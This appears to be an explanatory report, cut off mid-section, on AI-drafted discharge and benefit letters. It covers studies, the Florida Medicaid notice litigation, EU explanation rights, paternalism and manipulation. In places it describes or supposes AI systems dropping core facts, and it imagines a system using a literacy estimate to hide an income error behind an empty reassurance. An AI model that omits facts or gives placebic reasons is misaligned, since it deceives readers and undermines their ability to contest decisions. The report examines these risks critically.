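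The evidence on whether models leave out content when a reader is described as less literate is mixed and mostly indirect. In *DischargeSim* (2025), models talked to simulated patients with high or low health literacy about their discharge from hospital. The models communicated less well with low-literacy patients, but what they said was about as complete and accurate. This is the best evidence against MIRA's result carrying over to discharge letters, though patients in a conversation can ask for what is missing.

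Asking a model for simpler text does not always make it leave out facts. In *Ability of Large Language Models to Answer Patients’ Questions*, experts rated leaflets on uncommon eye diseases, and asking for a seventh-grade reading level did not significantly change the leaflets' accuracy or completeness. However, the omission experts noted most often in the seventh-grade leaflets was long-term monitoring, which patients need to know about. *RephQA* (2025) describes a worse case, in which a model trained to write more readably named only statins in an answer about cholesterol drugs and merged several other drug classes into one vague sentence. A model pushed to write simply can therefore leave out content even when the prompt doesn't describe the reader.

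A model drafting a letter may leave out less than the models in MIRA did. Those models had to infer which facts the person needed from a short question, whereas a drafting model can have the medicines, doses and dates in its prompt. But a note that a patient "doesn't understand" is a more explicit signal than a few everyday words in a question, and could lead the model to leave out more.

### When the file contains the person's own words

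The benefits office may have the woman's own writing, from an application form or an earlier complaint. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, studied this situation, in which an institution's system reads a person's writing. Priest told two models to rewrite real complaints about US financial companies in 36 styles while keeping every fact. The styles suggested writers of different ages, education levels and social status. Three AI systems then decided whether each person should receive money, some other remedy or nothing.

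Complaints written in more educated styles did slightly better. The largest gap on new complaints was for GPT-4o-mini, which awarded money 0.47 percentage points more often to complaints in a college-educated style than to the same complaints in a high-school style. Changes in the facts affected all three systems' decisions far more. Wording could still matter for an individual, though, because two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money in 2.6% to 6.3% of comparisons. When GPT-4o-mini had to state the writer's education, it labeled 92% of the versions college-educated, even though its decisions varied with style. An office therefore can't rule out this kind of bias by having the model estimate a claimant's education.

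Priest also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every complaint in one neutral style before a system made its decision. This cut the education gap in GPT-4o-mini's remedies by an estimated 94%, but it reversed the gap in another system's remedies. The systems were making decisions rather than writing explanations, so the results show that an absent person's writing style can affect what a system does, but not whether it affects how much a letter contains.

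*Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation by Large Language Models* found no major differences in readability or tone between health texts that models generated from records stating different races. The models are old, and the study did not test the effect of education or check whether the texts left out facts.

None of these studies measured whether a model leaves core facts out of a letter when the record or prompt describes the reader as less educated. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same medicines, dates and warning signs twice, once with a remark that the patient reads poorly, and counting the facts in each letter. In the meantime, a hospital can leave such remarks out of the prompt and still ask for plain wording.

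## What a benefit claimant must be told in order to contest a decision

Courts and legislators have already settled some of the core facts that a letter ending a benefit must include. Most of their rules are older than language models, and they protect people like the woman with the housing letter.

### What the Supreme Court meant by "tailored"

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. New York had let recipients object in writing, but they could not appear in person until after the payments ended. The justices thought written objections were unrealistic for most recipients, who lacked the education to write effectively and could not get professional help. They wrote that the opportunity to be heard must be "tailored to the capacities and circumstances of those who are to be heard."

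That phrase is weak support for fitting each explanation to its reader, because the Court gave every recipient the same right to appear and speak. It did not ask New York to find out who could write a good letter. The justices chose a procedure that would work for most people on welfare, which is closer to universal precautions than to sorting people by literacy.

*Goldberg* also requires "timely and adequate notice detailing the reasons for a proposed termination." Recipients often object that an agency has used wrong facts or misapplied a rule, and they can't find the mistake unless they know which facts and rule it used. In New York, a caseworker discussed any doubts with the recipient before the agency sent a letter. The justices called the combination of conversation and letter "probably the most effective method of communicating with recipients." If an office automates the letter and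 drops the conversation, recipients lose that chance to ask questions.

### Florida's Medicaid notices

*Chianne D. v. Harris* applied these principles to Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The case concerned people in Florida who lost coverage because the state judged their income too high. The Florida Health Justice Project, one of the two organizations that represented them, put their number at 497,918 by March 2024. On January 6, 2026, after a six-day trial, Judge Marcia Morales Howard of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled that the state's notices violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. She wrote in the court's *Findings of Fact & Conclusions of Law* (2026) that the notices "border on the incomprehensible."

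Florida used a mainframe system about 35 years old, not a language model, and caseworkers entered codes that produced stock reasons. But the letters went to people who could lose coverage, so the case shows how such letters fail outside an experiment.

A single notice could contain several sections headed "Medicaid" or "Medically Needy" (a program in which people pay a share of their medical costs). Each section listed some members of the household and gave a reason that might apply to only one of them, without showing which one. None of the agency's witnesses could give the judge a general rule for how the notices grouped people. Some notices indicated that coverage was ending for a person who would keep it.

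### A plain sentence without the reason

Clearer headings and simpler words would have fixed part of this, but not the standard explanation for a termination based on income: "Your household income is too high to qualify for this program." That sentence scores about grade 5.9 on the Flesch-Kincaid formula. A recipient could understand every word and still not know what income the state had counted, how many people it thought lived in the household, or what limit it had applied. Howard cited an earlier Arizona case in which a court rejected the reason "net income exceeds maximum allowable" because it gave people no way to check the decision.

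Other stock reasons were untrue. Caseworkers could select one to tell people that they would receive the "same type of assistance" in another program, when they were moving from full Medicaid to the program with cost sharing. Using a language model to put this reason into plainer English would only have made a false statement easier to believe.

Howard therefore barred Florida from ending anyone's coverage over income until its notices clearly stated what had been decided, named the people affected and gave enough detail to check the decision. Each of these could expose a different kind of mistake.

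| What Florida must tell the recipient | A mistake it could expose |
|---|---|
| Household size | The agency left out a child |
| Countable income | The agency used wages from a job that has ended |
| Eligibility category, and the reason for any change | The agency ended coverage after a birth too early |
| Income limits for the categories it tested | The agency applied the limit for a different category |

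Florida is allowed to link to a table of income limits by category and household size instead of printing the limits in the notice, because the state's computer system apparently did not store which ones it had applied. The table must already account for the income that the rules disregard, so that recipients can compare their own income with it directly. Someone who struggles with numbers or has no internet access may still be unable to open the link, find the right row and compare the two figures.

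*Case Explainer* (Avery, DeBriere and colleagues, 2026), a summary by organizations that brought the case, describes Jennifer V., a mother of seven whose one-year-old lost coverage. She learned only after finding a lawyer that the agency might have failed to count everyone in her household. If the notice had stated the household size, she could have spotted any error herself.

Kimber Taylor and her newborn remained eligible for Medicaid whatever her income was, because the program protects children and women who have recently given birth. When the state's call center told her that she earned too much, she believed it and ended up with medical bills. She needed to know which category the state had put her in and that her income didn't matter. An accurate income figure would not have helped her.

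The same reasoning applies to the invented housing letter, which states the woman's income and the limit but not the number of people in her household. If the limit depends on household size, and the office has left her son out of the count, both figures could look right to her while the decision was wrong. Household size would then be a core fact. A model could not supply it by rewriting a draft that lacked it, so the office would have to give it to the model from the case file.

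### Florida's defense

In Bardos, Moore and Lukis (2026), *Appellants’ Opening Brief*, the state's lawyers argue that due process does not require a notice to contain findings or calculations about the individual case. Florida's notices gave the date coverage would end, named the people losing it and explained how to request a hearing. Anyone who wanted the figures could visit one of 40 offices or phone the call center. In April 2024, agents answered 444,319 calls after an average wait of about 20 minutes. Chianne D., the mother the case is named after, learned by phone exactly what income the state had used.

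This argument has some merit, because a good conversation can explain more than a letter, and the Supreme Court praised the caseworker's conversation in *Goldberg*. But Florida left recipients to start the conversation, and many could not. Avery and colleagues report that the call center blocked 54% of the calls it received. The average wait for answered calls does not include those blocked calls. Agents also gave some callers badly wrong information. Howard ruled that the state could not meet its duty by making recipients obtain an adequate notice for themselves.

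Florida also objected to the cost. The Tampa Bay Times' *Florida failed to give due process to thousands kicked off Medicaid* (2026) quotes the state's lawyers as saying that adding case details would be an "extra-large project" that would divert money from other work. Howard accepted that the state would have to change its template but pointed out that its computers already held those details. Oregon had faced a similar problem in November 2023, when it restored benefits and paused some terminations until it could improve its notices.

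Earlier decisions gave Florida some support. US courts have accepted less individualized explanations when a new law cut benefits for everyone, and stock reasons when an agency refused disability benefits to people who had never received them. Howard distinguished those cases because Florida was taking away need-based support that people already had, based on facts about each household. She did not order the state to restore everyone's coverage immediately, since many people who had received bad notices really were over the limit.

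### The appeal

Florida appealed on February 5, 2026. On April 1, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (2026) refused to suspend the ruling during the appeal. According to the Florida Health Justice Project's *Eleventh Circuit Update in Florida Medicaid Notice Case* (2026), the state then had until May 1 to send corrected notices to people without coverage or reinstate their coverage. Venkatasubban reported in *Florida said it couldn’t fix confusing Medicaid notices* (2026) that the state had maintained it could not fix the notices, but needed only months to do so under the court order.

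When the appeals judges heard arguments in August, Judge Adalberto Jordan said, "This is pretty bad" (Sexton, 2026, *Judges grill DeSantis administration attorney over Medicaid termination letters*). On November 4, 2026, the court upheld Howard's decision. The permanent injunction stands, according to the National Health Law Program's *Chianne D. et al v. Jason Weida, Middle District of Florida*. Before Florida ends anyone's coverage over income, it must therefore give that person the figures it used, as Venkatasubban notes in *Appeals court upholds ruling that Florida's Medicaid termination notices were unconstitutional* (2026).

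### Individual facts for an average reader

The Florida ruling does not require letters that match each recipient's literacy. Howard asked whether an "average Medicaid recipient" could understand the notices, and added in a footnote that the case involved no "special problem of comprehension specific to the recipients." One of the decisions she cited there, *Soberal-Perez v. Heckler* (1983), went against Spanish speakers who had received Social Security notices in English.

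So the ruling requires content specific to the person and wording that suits recipients in general. One plain template, with each person's figures filled in correctly, could satisfy it. Writing for the average recipient is still demanding, because most people on Medicaid may be unable to follow a letter that an official finds clear. Even the agency's witnesses struggled with some of Florida's notices.

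This standard gives less protection to a claimant who reads far below the average. An office can help her by doing more than the Constitution requires, such as phoning her.

### European rules on explanations

Article 12 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to give people information about the use of their data in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form, in clear and plain language. Children are the only readers it singles out. European data protection authorities adopted guidelines in 2018 that interpret "intelligible" to mean that "an average member of the intended audience" should understand the information. A benefits office should therefore write for claimants rather than lawyers, but the guidelines do not require it to estimate how well each claimant reads.

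Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, when an organization makes a significant decision about someone entirely by automated means, that person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that this entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles that had actually produced her result.

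Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. In the housing case, the explanation could be one sentence: "If your monthly income were $2,000 or less, your benefit would continue." This is easy to read and lets the claimant compare the limit with her payslips, provided that she also learns what income the office recorded.

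The judgment links the explanation to a person's right to contest an automated decision. She needs to understand the explanation to act on it, much as informed consent in medicine depends on what a patient can understand. The explanation must address her own case, but Article 12 sets a general standard for how clear it must be.

The right of access may also be too slow for someone with an appeal deadline. She has to know the right exists and make a request, and the organization normally has a month to reply, which it can extend by two more in complex cases. If she has 30 days to appeal, the explanation could arrive too late. An office can avoid this problem by putting the reason and the figures in its first letter.

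Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even when a decision isn't fully automated. A person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part that a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The article does not mention literacy or specify who must be able to understand the explanation. A claimant could argue that "meaningful" entitles her to more help, but the article does not require anyone to measure her reading or write her a special version. The Act also bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but that ban concerns manipulation.

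Article 86 is also limited to decisions that an authority bases on the output of a high-risk system. If a caseworker decides to stop a benefit and a language model only drafts the letter, the article probably doesn't cover the claimant, even though the model may have left out her appeal deadline.

Under the Act as adopted, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main high-risk rules until December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. The proposal did not list Article 86 among the rules to be delayed, but it did include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. People could therefore dispute how far a claimant can rely on Article 86 before those rules apply.

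### What affected people ask, and what they think they understand

Lists of legally required facts may leave out things people want to know. For *Information That Matters* (2024), Schmude, Koesten and colleagues interviewed people with little knowledge of AI about two systems, one that predicts job seekers' employment prospects and one that monitors health. Participants asked whatever they wanted, received spoken answers and decided whether they would adopt the system. They asked about its data and context, how people would use it and how it worked.

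People's questions about the system depended partly on how dangerous they thought it was. Those who saw high risks wanted to know why an organization would deploy it, while those who saw low risks asked more about how it worked. Two claimants with the same reading ability could therefore want different explanations. A letter can give the name and phone number of someone who will answer questions it doesn't cover.

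The participants became more confident after hearing the answers, but their understanding did not always improve as much. Some had trouble finding the information they needed or judging how much they had understood, and some tried to rely on others to understand it for them. Taylor's experience shows the harm that misplaced confidence can do. "You earn too much" is easy to understand, but it gave her no reason to suspect that the state had applied the wrong rule. Teach-back would reveal more of these problems than asking claimants whether a letter is clear.

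An earlier study by the same group, *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), included 30 people, some who might use a decision system and others who would be affected by it. The researchers explained the system through text, a dialogue or an interactive display. Dialogue engaged participants more and helped the researchers see more clearly what participants had understood. Participants understood the system in different ways, which influenced how fair they thought it was.

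The study was small and qualitative, so it can't show which format works best. No participant in either study was contesting a real decision about their own income. A claimant with rent to pay may read more carefully than a volunteer, or may be too frightened to take much in.

### Tools for benefit letters

Some organizations already help people with the language of benefits. Indiana has a plain-language tool for unemployment insurance. Propel, a company whose app lets Americans check their food-benefit balance, explains food-benefit notices.

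Such help can do more before the agency sends its letter than after. Before sending it, the agency can add the household size and income from its own records and correct a misleading reason. An outside service used afterward, like a claimant's own assistant, can explain what "countable income" means but cannot supply a figure that the letter lacks.

Claimants can miss a fact in a letter because of its layout. In Social Security Scotland's letter tests (July 2026), layout mattered as well as simple words. Recipients of Florida's notices had to work through several sections, some of them contradictory, before they reached the one that ended their coverage. According to Avery and colleagues, one of the state's own witnesses called the notices "very chunky" and described having to "read and read" without learning from the first page what was going on. A model that rewrites each paragraph separately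 would leave the paragraphs in the same order, so the agency would also have to redesign the template to put the decision, the person affected and the appeal deadline on the first page.

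## When fitting an explanation becomes paternalism

The law requires a benefit notice to include certain facts but lets the sender choose the wording, the order and any further detail. A sender who makes these choices for the reader's own good, without asking, may be acting paternalistically.

### What counts as paternalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests three conditions for *paternalism*: one person interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, without the other's consent, and only because they believe the other will be better off. A law that makes drivers wear seat belts for their own safety is a standard example.

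*Epistemic paternalism* is interference with how people find things out, in order to improve what they believe or understand. The philosopher Alvin Goldman discussed it in 1991, using the example of judges who keep evidence from a jury because it would probably mislead them. *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value* (Pritchard, 2013) quotes Goldman's remark that rules excluding such evidence protect jurors from their own "folly", much as parents keep dangerous toys from children.

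*Epistemic Paternalism* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2013) defines an act as epistemically paternalistic if it interferes with someone's freedom to inquire as they see fit, without consulting them, in order to improve what they know or understand. The book defends the practice on the ground that people overestimate their own reasoning, so they see the point of aids and advice for others but not for themselves.

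Jackson, in *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, would tighten this definition. The test should be whether people consented, since a sender can consult them and then ignore their answer. The interference must also be intentional and significant. If a model accidentally drops a warning from a discharge letter, that is a mistake rather than paternalism. A hospital acts paternalistically if it tells the model to leave out warnings so as not to confuse weak readers, or if it discovers accidental omissions and keeps the tool because it thinks those readers are better off without the warnings.

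### Four changes to a letter

Putting an explanation in simpler words hardly interferes with anyone's inquiry if the facts stay the same. It lets readers who couldn't follow the original learn more.

Changing the order of information can interfere with a person's decision, because people may weigh facts differently depending on which they read first. Jackson cites evidence that order can influence which treatment patients choose, and that putting the most important information first can improve their decisions. A benefits office that moves the appeal deadline to the first page directs the claimant's attention to it without hiding anything from her.

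Leaving out facts is closest to what Goldman's judge does. A recommendation printed beside a set of options is only advice, but one that replaces the options goes further than leaving out facts, because the reader loses both the facts about the other options and the chance to choose one.

Whether leaving something out is paternalistic depends partly on the sender's aim. A hospital might leave a drug's chemistry out of a discharge letter to help the patient understand the dose. But if it leaves out the side effects so that the patient will take the pills, it is controlling what the patient knows for the sake of their health, which is ordinary paternalism.

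Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, argues that epistemic paternalists can't easily separate the aim of improving people's beliefs from the aim of improving their lives. If better beliefs are valuable because they improve people's lives, a paternalist must accept worsening people's beliefs whenever that would improve their lives more. Bullock's examples include deceiving patients with placebos and not mentioning side effects that a warning might cause. If better beliefs are valuable only for their own sake, Bullock finds it implausible that they ever justify interfering with a competent adult. A hospital that leaves out facts for the patient's own good therefore needs some other principle for deciding where to stop.

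### Why informed consent requires adapting

The best argument for adapting a text is that a text can't inform a reader who can't follow it. If a hospital gives two patients the same page and only one can read it, only that patient can make an informed choice.

*Informed consent* is the requirement that patients understand and agree to a treatment before it begins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, it replaced an older medical ethos based on trust in doctors' decisions. *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics* (Manson and O'Neill, 2007) argues that consent depends on successful communication between the people involved. It also argues that consent can never be fully specific or fully explicit, and that more specific consent is not always ethically better. By that standard, a longer explanation is not necessarily more respectful.

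The UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) sets out what British doctors must tell patients. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which made it more likely that her baby would be large. A vaginal birth carried a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders get stuck. Her doctor didn't mention this risk to diabetic patients because she believed most of them would then ask for a caesarean, against what she saw as their best interests. Complications during the birth left Montgomery's son with serious disabilities. The court concluded that Montgomery would probably have chosen a caesarean if told of the risk, and that her son would then have been unharmed.

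Under the ruling, a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of *material risks* and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would. A doctor can't judge whether a risk is material from a percentage alone. The justices cited an Australian patient for whom a risk of blindness in one eye was especially serious because she was already blind in the other.

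The justices also required the information to be comprehensible. A doctor does not fulfill the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" that she can't reasonably be expected to grasp. This supports plain wording, and the blind patient's case supports some tailoring of content. But that tailoring depends on what matters to the patient, not on how well she reads, and it adds to the facts that any reasonable patient would want. If a patient's record shows that he is blind in one eye, a model should give more prominence to a risk to the other eye. It has no reason to omit that risk because he left school at 15.

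British law once came closer to sorting patients by education. In *Sidaway*, the leading case before *Montgomery*, Lord Diplock would have let medical opinion determine what doctors disclosed, but made an exception for highly educated men of experience. The justices in *Montgomery* rejected the assumption that patients can't understand medical matters.

The court in *Montgomery* kept a *therapeutic exception*, which lets doctors withhold a risk if they reasonably consider that disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health. It does not let them withhold a risk to prevent a choice they think unwise, as Montgomery's doctor had done. Low literacy does not meet the exception either, because difficulty with reading does not make a fact harmful to know.

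### An assessment the reader never requested

The man with the discharge letter gave the hospital his details so that it could treat him, and he might reasonably object if it used them to judge how well he reads. A defender of tailoring could reply that nobody puts everything known about a drug into a letter, and that any writer has to choose what to include with some reader in mind.

That reply justifies selecting what to explain, but not selecting differently for each person based on a hidden estimate of their literacy. A hospital can leave the chemistry out of everyone's letter because it has no bearing on what patients must do. It can defend that rule publicly, and any patient can challenge it. But if the hospital classes a patient as a poor reader without his knowledge, he can't challenge that judgment or the letter based on it.

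Even Ahlstrom-Vij's defense of epistemic paternalism offers little support for leaving facts out of a letter because a system estimates that the recipient reads poorly. Croce explains in *Epistemic Paternalism and the Service Conception of Epistemic Authority* that Ahlstrom-Vij requires evidence that everyone affected is highly likely to benefit, compared with the relevant alternatives. In the earlier example of an estimator that was right 80% of the time, 14 of the 38 people it flagged were skilled readers. Those 14 would be worse off if their letters left out facts they could have used. Plain wording for everyone comes much closer to meeting the condition, because even medical students understood the plainer letter better in the Turin study.

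Asking people what kind of explanation they want would remove the objection that fitting it to them is paternalistic. If a patient ticks a box for a short letter and the hospital sends him one, it has respected his wishes.

### What a fuller version can and cannot repair

A reader can't notice that a detail is missing if he never knew it existed. The obvious remedy is to offer a fuller version alongside the short one, on paper as well as online. This works well for background detail, especially if the offer is specific. An offer such as "The full letter explains how the medicine works and lists its rare side effects" gives the reader enough information to judge whether he wants it, unlike "More information is available."

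Offering a fuller letter can't make up for a missing core fact. In *Montgomery*, the justices criticized an older approach that gave weight to whether the patient had asked about risks. Patients who know more can more easily ask precise questions, so that approach failed the patients who most needed information. A link to a fuller letter has the same weakness. The retired nurse will click it to check for interactions between her medicines, but a man who has never heard of drug interactions may see no reason to.

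An AI system can avoid much of the harm from misjudging a reader by changing only the wording of an explanation and keeping the content fixed. A skilled reader mistaken for a weak one gets shorter sentences but the same facts. Someone has to check that no facts were lost, because models have sometimes dropped them when a question was simply worded.

Cutting content is risky even when the estimate of literacy is right, because a hospital can know how well a patient reads without knowing which warnings he needs. Suppose it gives a man new tablets and leaves out the warning that they can cause dizziness, because it fears the warning will distract him from the dose. It doesn't know that he climbs a ladder every autumn to clear his gutters, and could fall if he gets dizzy.

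People can also choose to know less. The justices in *Montgomery* accepted that a doctor need not discuss risks with a patient who makes it clear that she would rather not. Bullock notes that forcing unwanted medical information on someone is itself epistemic paternalism, so a long letter can be paternalistic as well as a short one. But the choice belongs to the patient, and a model that treats a low literacy score as a refusal makes that choice for her. Putting rare risks on a separate page with a clear heading lets a patient who wants less detail leave them unread.

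### Whether plain language feels patronizing

A reader who gets every fact may still feel insulted by the letter's wording. The closest research is on *elderspeak*, a simplified way of talking to older people that often resembles baby talk. In *Elderspeak from the perspective of hospitalised geriatric patients*, Friedland, Schönenberg and colleagues (2026) showed 45 patients in a German hospital two videos of the same care scene. The nurse spoke neutrally in one video, but in the other used phrases such as "my dear," said "we" instead of "you," and spoke loudly and slowly with exaggerated emphasis.

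The patients, whose average age was 82, disliked elderspeak. Only one preferred it, while 88.9% preferred neutral language. On a five-point scale, average agreement with "I feel treated disrespectfully" was 3.96 for elderspeak and 1.16 for neutral speech. One patient recalled a nurse saying "my princess" the week before.

This experiment can't show whether plain sentences offend people, because the video combined several irritating habits. The researchers also excluded patients with dementia or marked cognitive problems, and most participants had at least a mid-level education.

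Shaw, Ward and Weimar (2023), in *Do Older Adults Appraise Elderspeak Communication as Patronizing or Respectful*, tried to separate the effects of different features of elderspeak. They had 31 older adults rate 41 audio clips of nursing staff caring for hospital patients with dementia. Neutral clips averaged 1.7 out of 5 for sounding patronizing, and clips with features of elderspeak averaged between 2.1 and 2.9. Listeners rated ten of the eleven features, including short words, as significantly more patronizing than neutral speech.

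That result suggests that simple wording isn't always welcome. But it rests on very few clips for each feature, so something else about those clips may have annoyed the listeners. Listeners also found short words less patronizing when the speaker added exaggerated intonation, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of this research. García (2026) argues in *The two faces of elderspeak* that people usually feel patronized by a combination of cues, and that simpler sentences can help them understand without insulting them if the tone stays neutral.

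Condescension can harm people even when they understand what they hear. The University of Kansas' *Elderspeak*, a page written with the psychologist Susan Kemper, describes experiments in which young speakers gave older listeners directions on a map. The speakers slipped into elderspeak even though the listeners had shown no sign of difficulty. The listeners found the right places but worried that they had misunderstood. A patient who reads a letter correctly but doubts himself might put off taking his tablets until he can ask someone.

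A daughter or district nurse who reads a childish letter could also think less of the man it was written for. In *Evaluations of elderspeak in a caregiving context*, by Balsis and Carpenter, 188 observers negatively judged both the people who used elderspeak and the people who received it.

All these experiments tested speech, and in all but the map experiments, participants judged how staff or relatives spoke to someone else. A letter has no pitch or volume, so its writer can avoid most of what the patients disliked. "Take one tablet every morning" and "Let's take our tablet every morning!" are both short, but only the first is polite. Sending everyone the same plain letter should help further, because it implies nothing about any one reader.

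García, by contrast, wants communication fitted to each older person, based on how they respond and on an assessment of their hearing, memory and language. That could help someone with dementia, whose needs change as the disease progresses. This approach involves meeting the person and correcting mistakes along the way, unlike a system that guesses from a record and mails a letter.

### Who decides when a professional signs the letter

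*Montgomery* suggests a way to divide the work between a hospital, a doctor and a model. Identifying the risks of an operation takes medical expertise. The patient is entitled to decide which risks to run, so whether to tell him about them is not a purely medical question. How best to explain them, though, calls for the doctor's skill and judgment.

A hospital could therefore use the legal test to set a list of risks and alternatives for each treatment. The doctor would add whatever else this patient is likely to care about. The model would only draft the explanation, and the doctor would approve the wording. Only the doctor may invoke the therapeutic exception, because the doctor can judge whether learning a fact would seriously harm this patient's health.

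The doctor should not have full discretion over everything else. Croce argues that expertise in a subject doesn't by itself qualify someone to interfere with another person's inquiry. In his example, a brilliant mathematician advises a young colleague to work through a solved problem for himself, then forgets her advice and blurts out the answer. Similarly, a cardiologist can know a drug thoroughly and still misjudge what her patient needs to hear. Clinicians often misjudge their patients' health literacy, so a doctor who thinks a shorter letter would suit the man should ask him.

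The justices also worried that leaving disclosure to doctors would allow differences in disclosure that reflect only how much each doctor respects patients. A drafting tool with a "level of detail" setting that each clinician adjusts at will would bring those differences back. Showing the doctor the list of required facts next to the draft would also help, since a draft can read well even when facts are missing.

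A caseworker has no medical judgment to make, and the woman's right to appeal does not depend on whether the caseworker thinks an appeal would be good for her. So the caseworker can improve the wording of her letter and offer help, but has no authority to leave out her right to appeal.

### A patient with two treatments to choose from

Suppose the 71-year-old man has a narrowed heart valve and can either have an operation or keep taking tablets. In this invented case, the operation relieves symptoms in 80 of 100 patients but causes a stroke in 2, while the tablets relieve symptoms in 40 and cause no strokes. His doctor prefers the operation, and a model that has estimated his literacy as low drafts the letter.

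The model first changes "a 2% risk of perioperative stroke" to "Of 100 people who have this operation, 2 have a stroke during it or soon after." The patient loses nothing by this change. Someone who thinks tailoring always requires consent would object to the hidden estimate of his literacy, but not to the new sentence, because the hospital could send it to every patient.

Next, the model describes the operation before the tablets, without leaving out any facts. But if only weak readers get this order and some of them stop after the first page, those readers will in effect have read about only one option. The hospital can prevent this by naming both treatments in the opening sentence.

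The model then removes an account of how the valve narrowed. Few patients would choose differently because of it, and the fuller version can include it. But under *Montgomery*, the adaptation becomes unacceptable if it leaves out the stroke risk, because a reasonable patient would want to weigh that risk.

Adding "Your doctor recommends the operation" would be fine if the letter still described both treatments fairly. The justices expected doctors to explain which option they prefer, once the patient knows the considerations for and against each. "You need an operation. We will call you with a date" is simple enough for a child to read, but it takes away the patient's choice. A question phrased to get one answer can do the same. *Words and Language Matter* warns that asking a patient "You don't want CPR? Do you?" creates only an illusion of choice.

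| View | First unacceptable change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All tailoring requires consent | Choosing the wording from a hidden estimate | He never agreed to an assessment |
| *Montgomery* | Leaving out the stroke risk | A reasonable patient would attach significance to it |
| Ahlstrom-Vij's conditions for epistemic paternalism | Leaving out the stroke risk | Some patients would be worse informed |
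| Paternalism for the sake of health | Possibly none | The operation might be best for him |

Two different views draw the line at the stroke risk, and that is the most defensible place to draw it. A stricter line would rule out some harmless help with wording, although a hospital can avoid that dispute by writing plainly for everyone. A looser line depends on the doctor being right about what is best for the man, who may have reasons that aren't in any record. If his wife can't manage without him, for example, he might put up with breathlessness for years rather than accept a 2% chance of a stroke.

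## When a fitted explanation becomes manipulation

The doctor preferred the operation because it seemed best for the heart patient. Suppose instead that the hospital earns more from operations than from tablets, and leaves the stroke risk out of his letter so that he will agree. He would read the same words, but the omission would now serve the hospital. *Manipulation* means influencing people's decisions in ways that bypass their judgment, usually without their noticing. Unlike paternalism, which aims at the reader's good, manipulation is usually meant to benefit someone else. The two can overlap, as when someone manipulates a friend for the friend's own good.

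### Who gains when the reader accepts a decision

The sender of an explanation often has a conflict of interest, because it gains if the reader accepts something that may be bad for them. An insurer saves money when a patient doesn't challenge a refusal. A benefits office has fewer appeals to hear when claimants accept its decisions, and a hospital short of beds gains when a patient goes home early without complaint. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems*, warned that designers could use explanations to deceive users for the benefit of others.

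An estimate of the reader's literacy makes manipulation easier because it helps an AI system guess which reasons the reader can't check. Suppose a benefits office has averaged a claimant's pay over the wrong three months. It could tell an accountant which months it used, and the accountant would spot the mistake. It could tell a claimant with low literacy, "We looked carefully at your income and followed the rules." That sentence would hide the mistake while appearing to meet the office's legal duty to give reasons.

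One way to tell honest fitting from manipulation is whether the sender could openly explain its choices to the reader. An office could tell readers that it uses short sentences so that everyone can follow the letter, but it could hardly tell them that it left out the figures because they were unlikely to check them.

### Reasons that say nothing

People sometimes accept a reason that contains no information. In an experiment published in 1978, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copy machine. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% agreed without being given a reason, and 94% agreed when told the researcher was in a rush. Almost as many, 93%, agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies."

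Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested empty explanations in a diet app. These *placebic* explanations, named after placebos, look like reasons but contain no new information. One example was "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." Thirty people with IT backgrounds used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, compared with four out of ten in the group with empty explanations and four out of ten in the group with real ones. Trust ratings were also similar in the last two groups. With only ten people per group, chance could explain these differences, and the decision was low-stakes.

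A larger, more recent experiment used a task closer to a benefit claim. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 US adults to choose the best age for invented people to start drawing Social Security, the US public pension. A third of the participants got useful explanations during practice, such as that someone with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. Another third got empty ones, such as that filing at 70 produces the most benefits, and the rest got none.

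In the test that followed, people who had received useful explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years after empty explanations and 2.87 after none. The difference between the last two is small enough to be chance. People were about equally satisfied with the AI whether its explanations were useful or empty, so an office that judged its letters by satisfaction alone might not notice that they no longer contained reasons.

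Empty and false reasons can also backfire. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none. People also seem to accept weak reasons more readily when little is at stake. A woman about to lose her housing benefit may therefore read more critically than someone waiting for a copy machine, but she still has to know what a proper reason would contain.

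Honest detail can reduce trust. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), participants trusted a reliable software system less when it gave full explanations than when it gave none, possibly because the explanations were too long or complex. Anyone who only wants readers to accept a system's decisions may therefore do better by telling them less.

### True reasons that hide the important one

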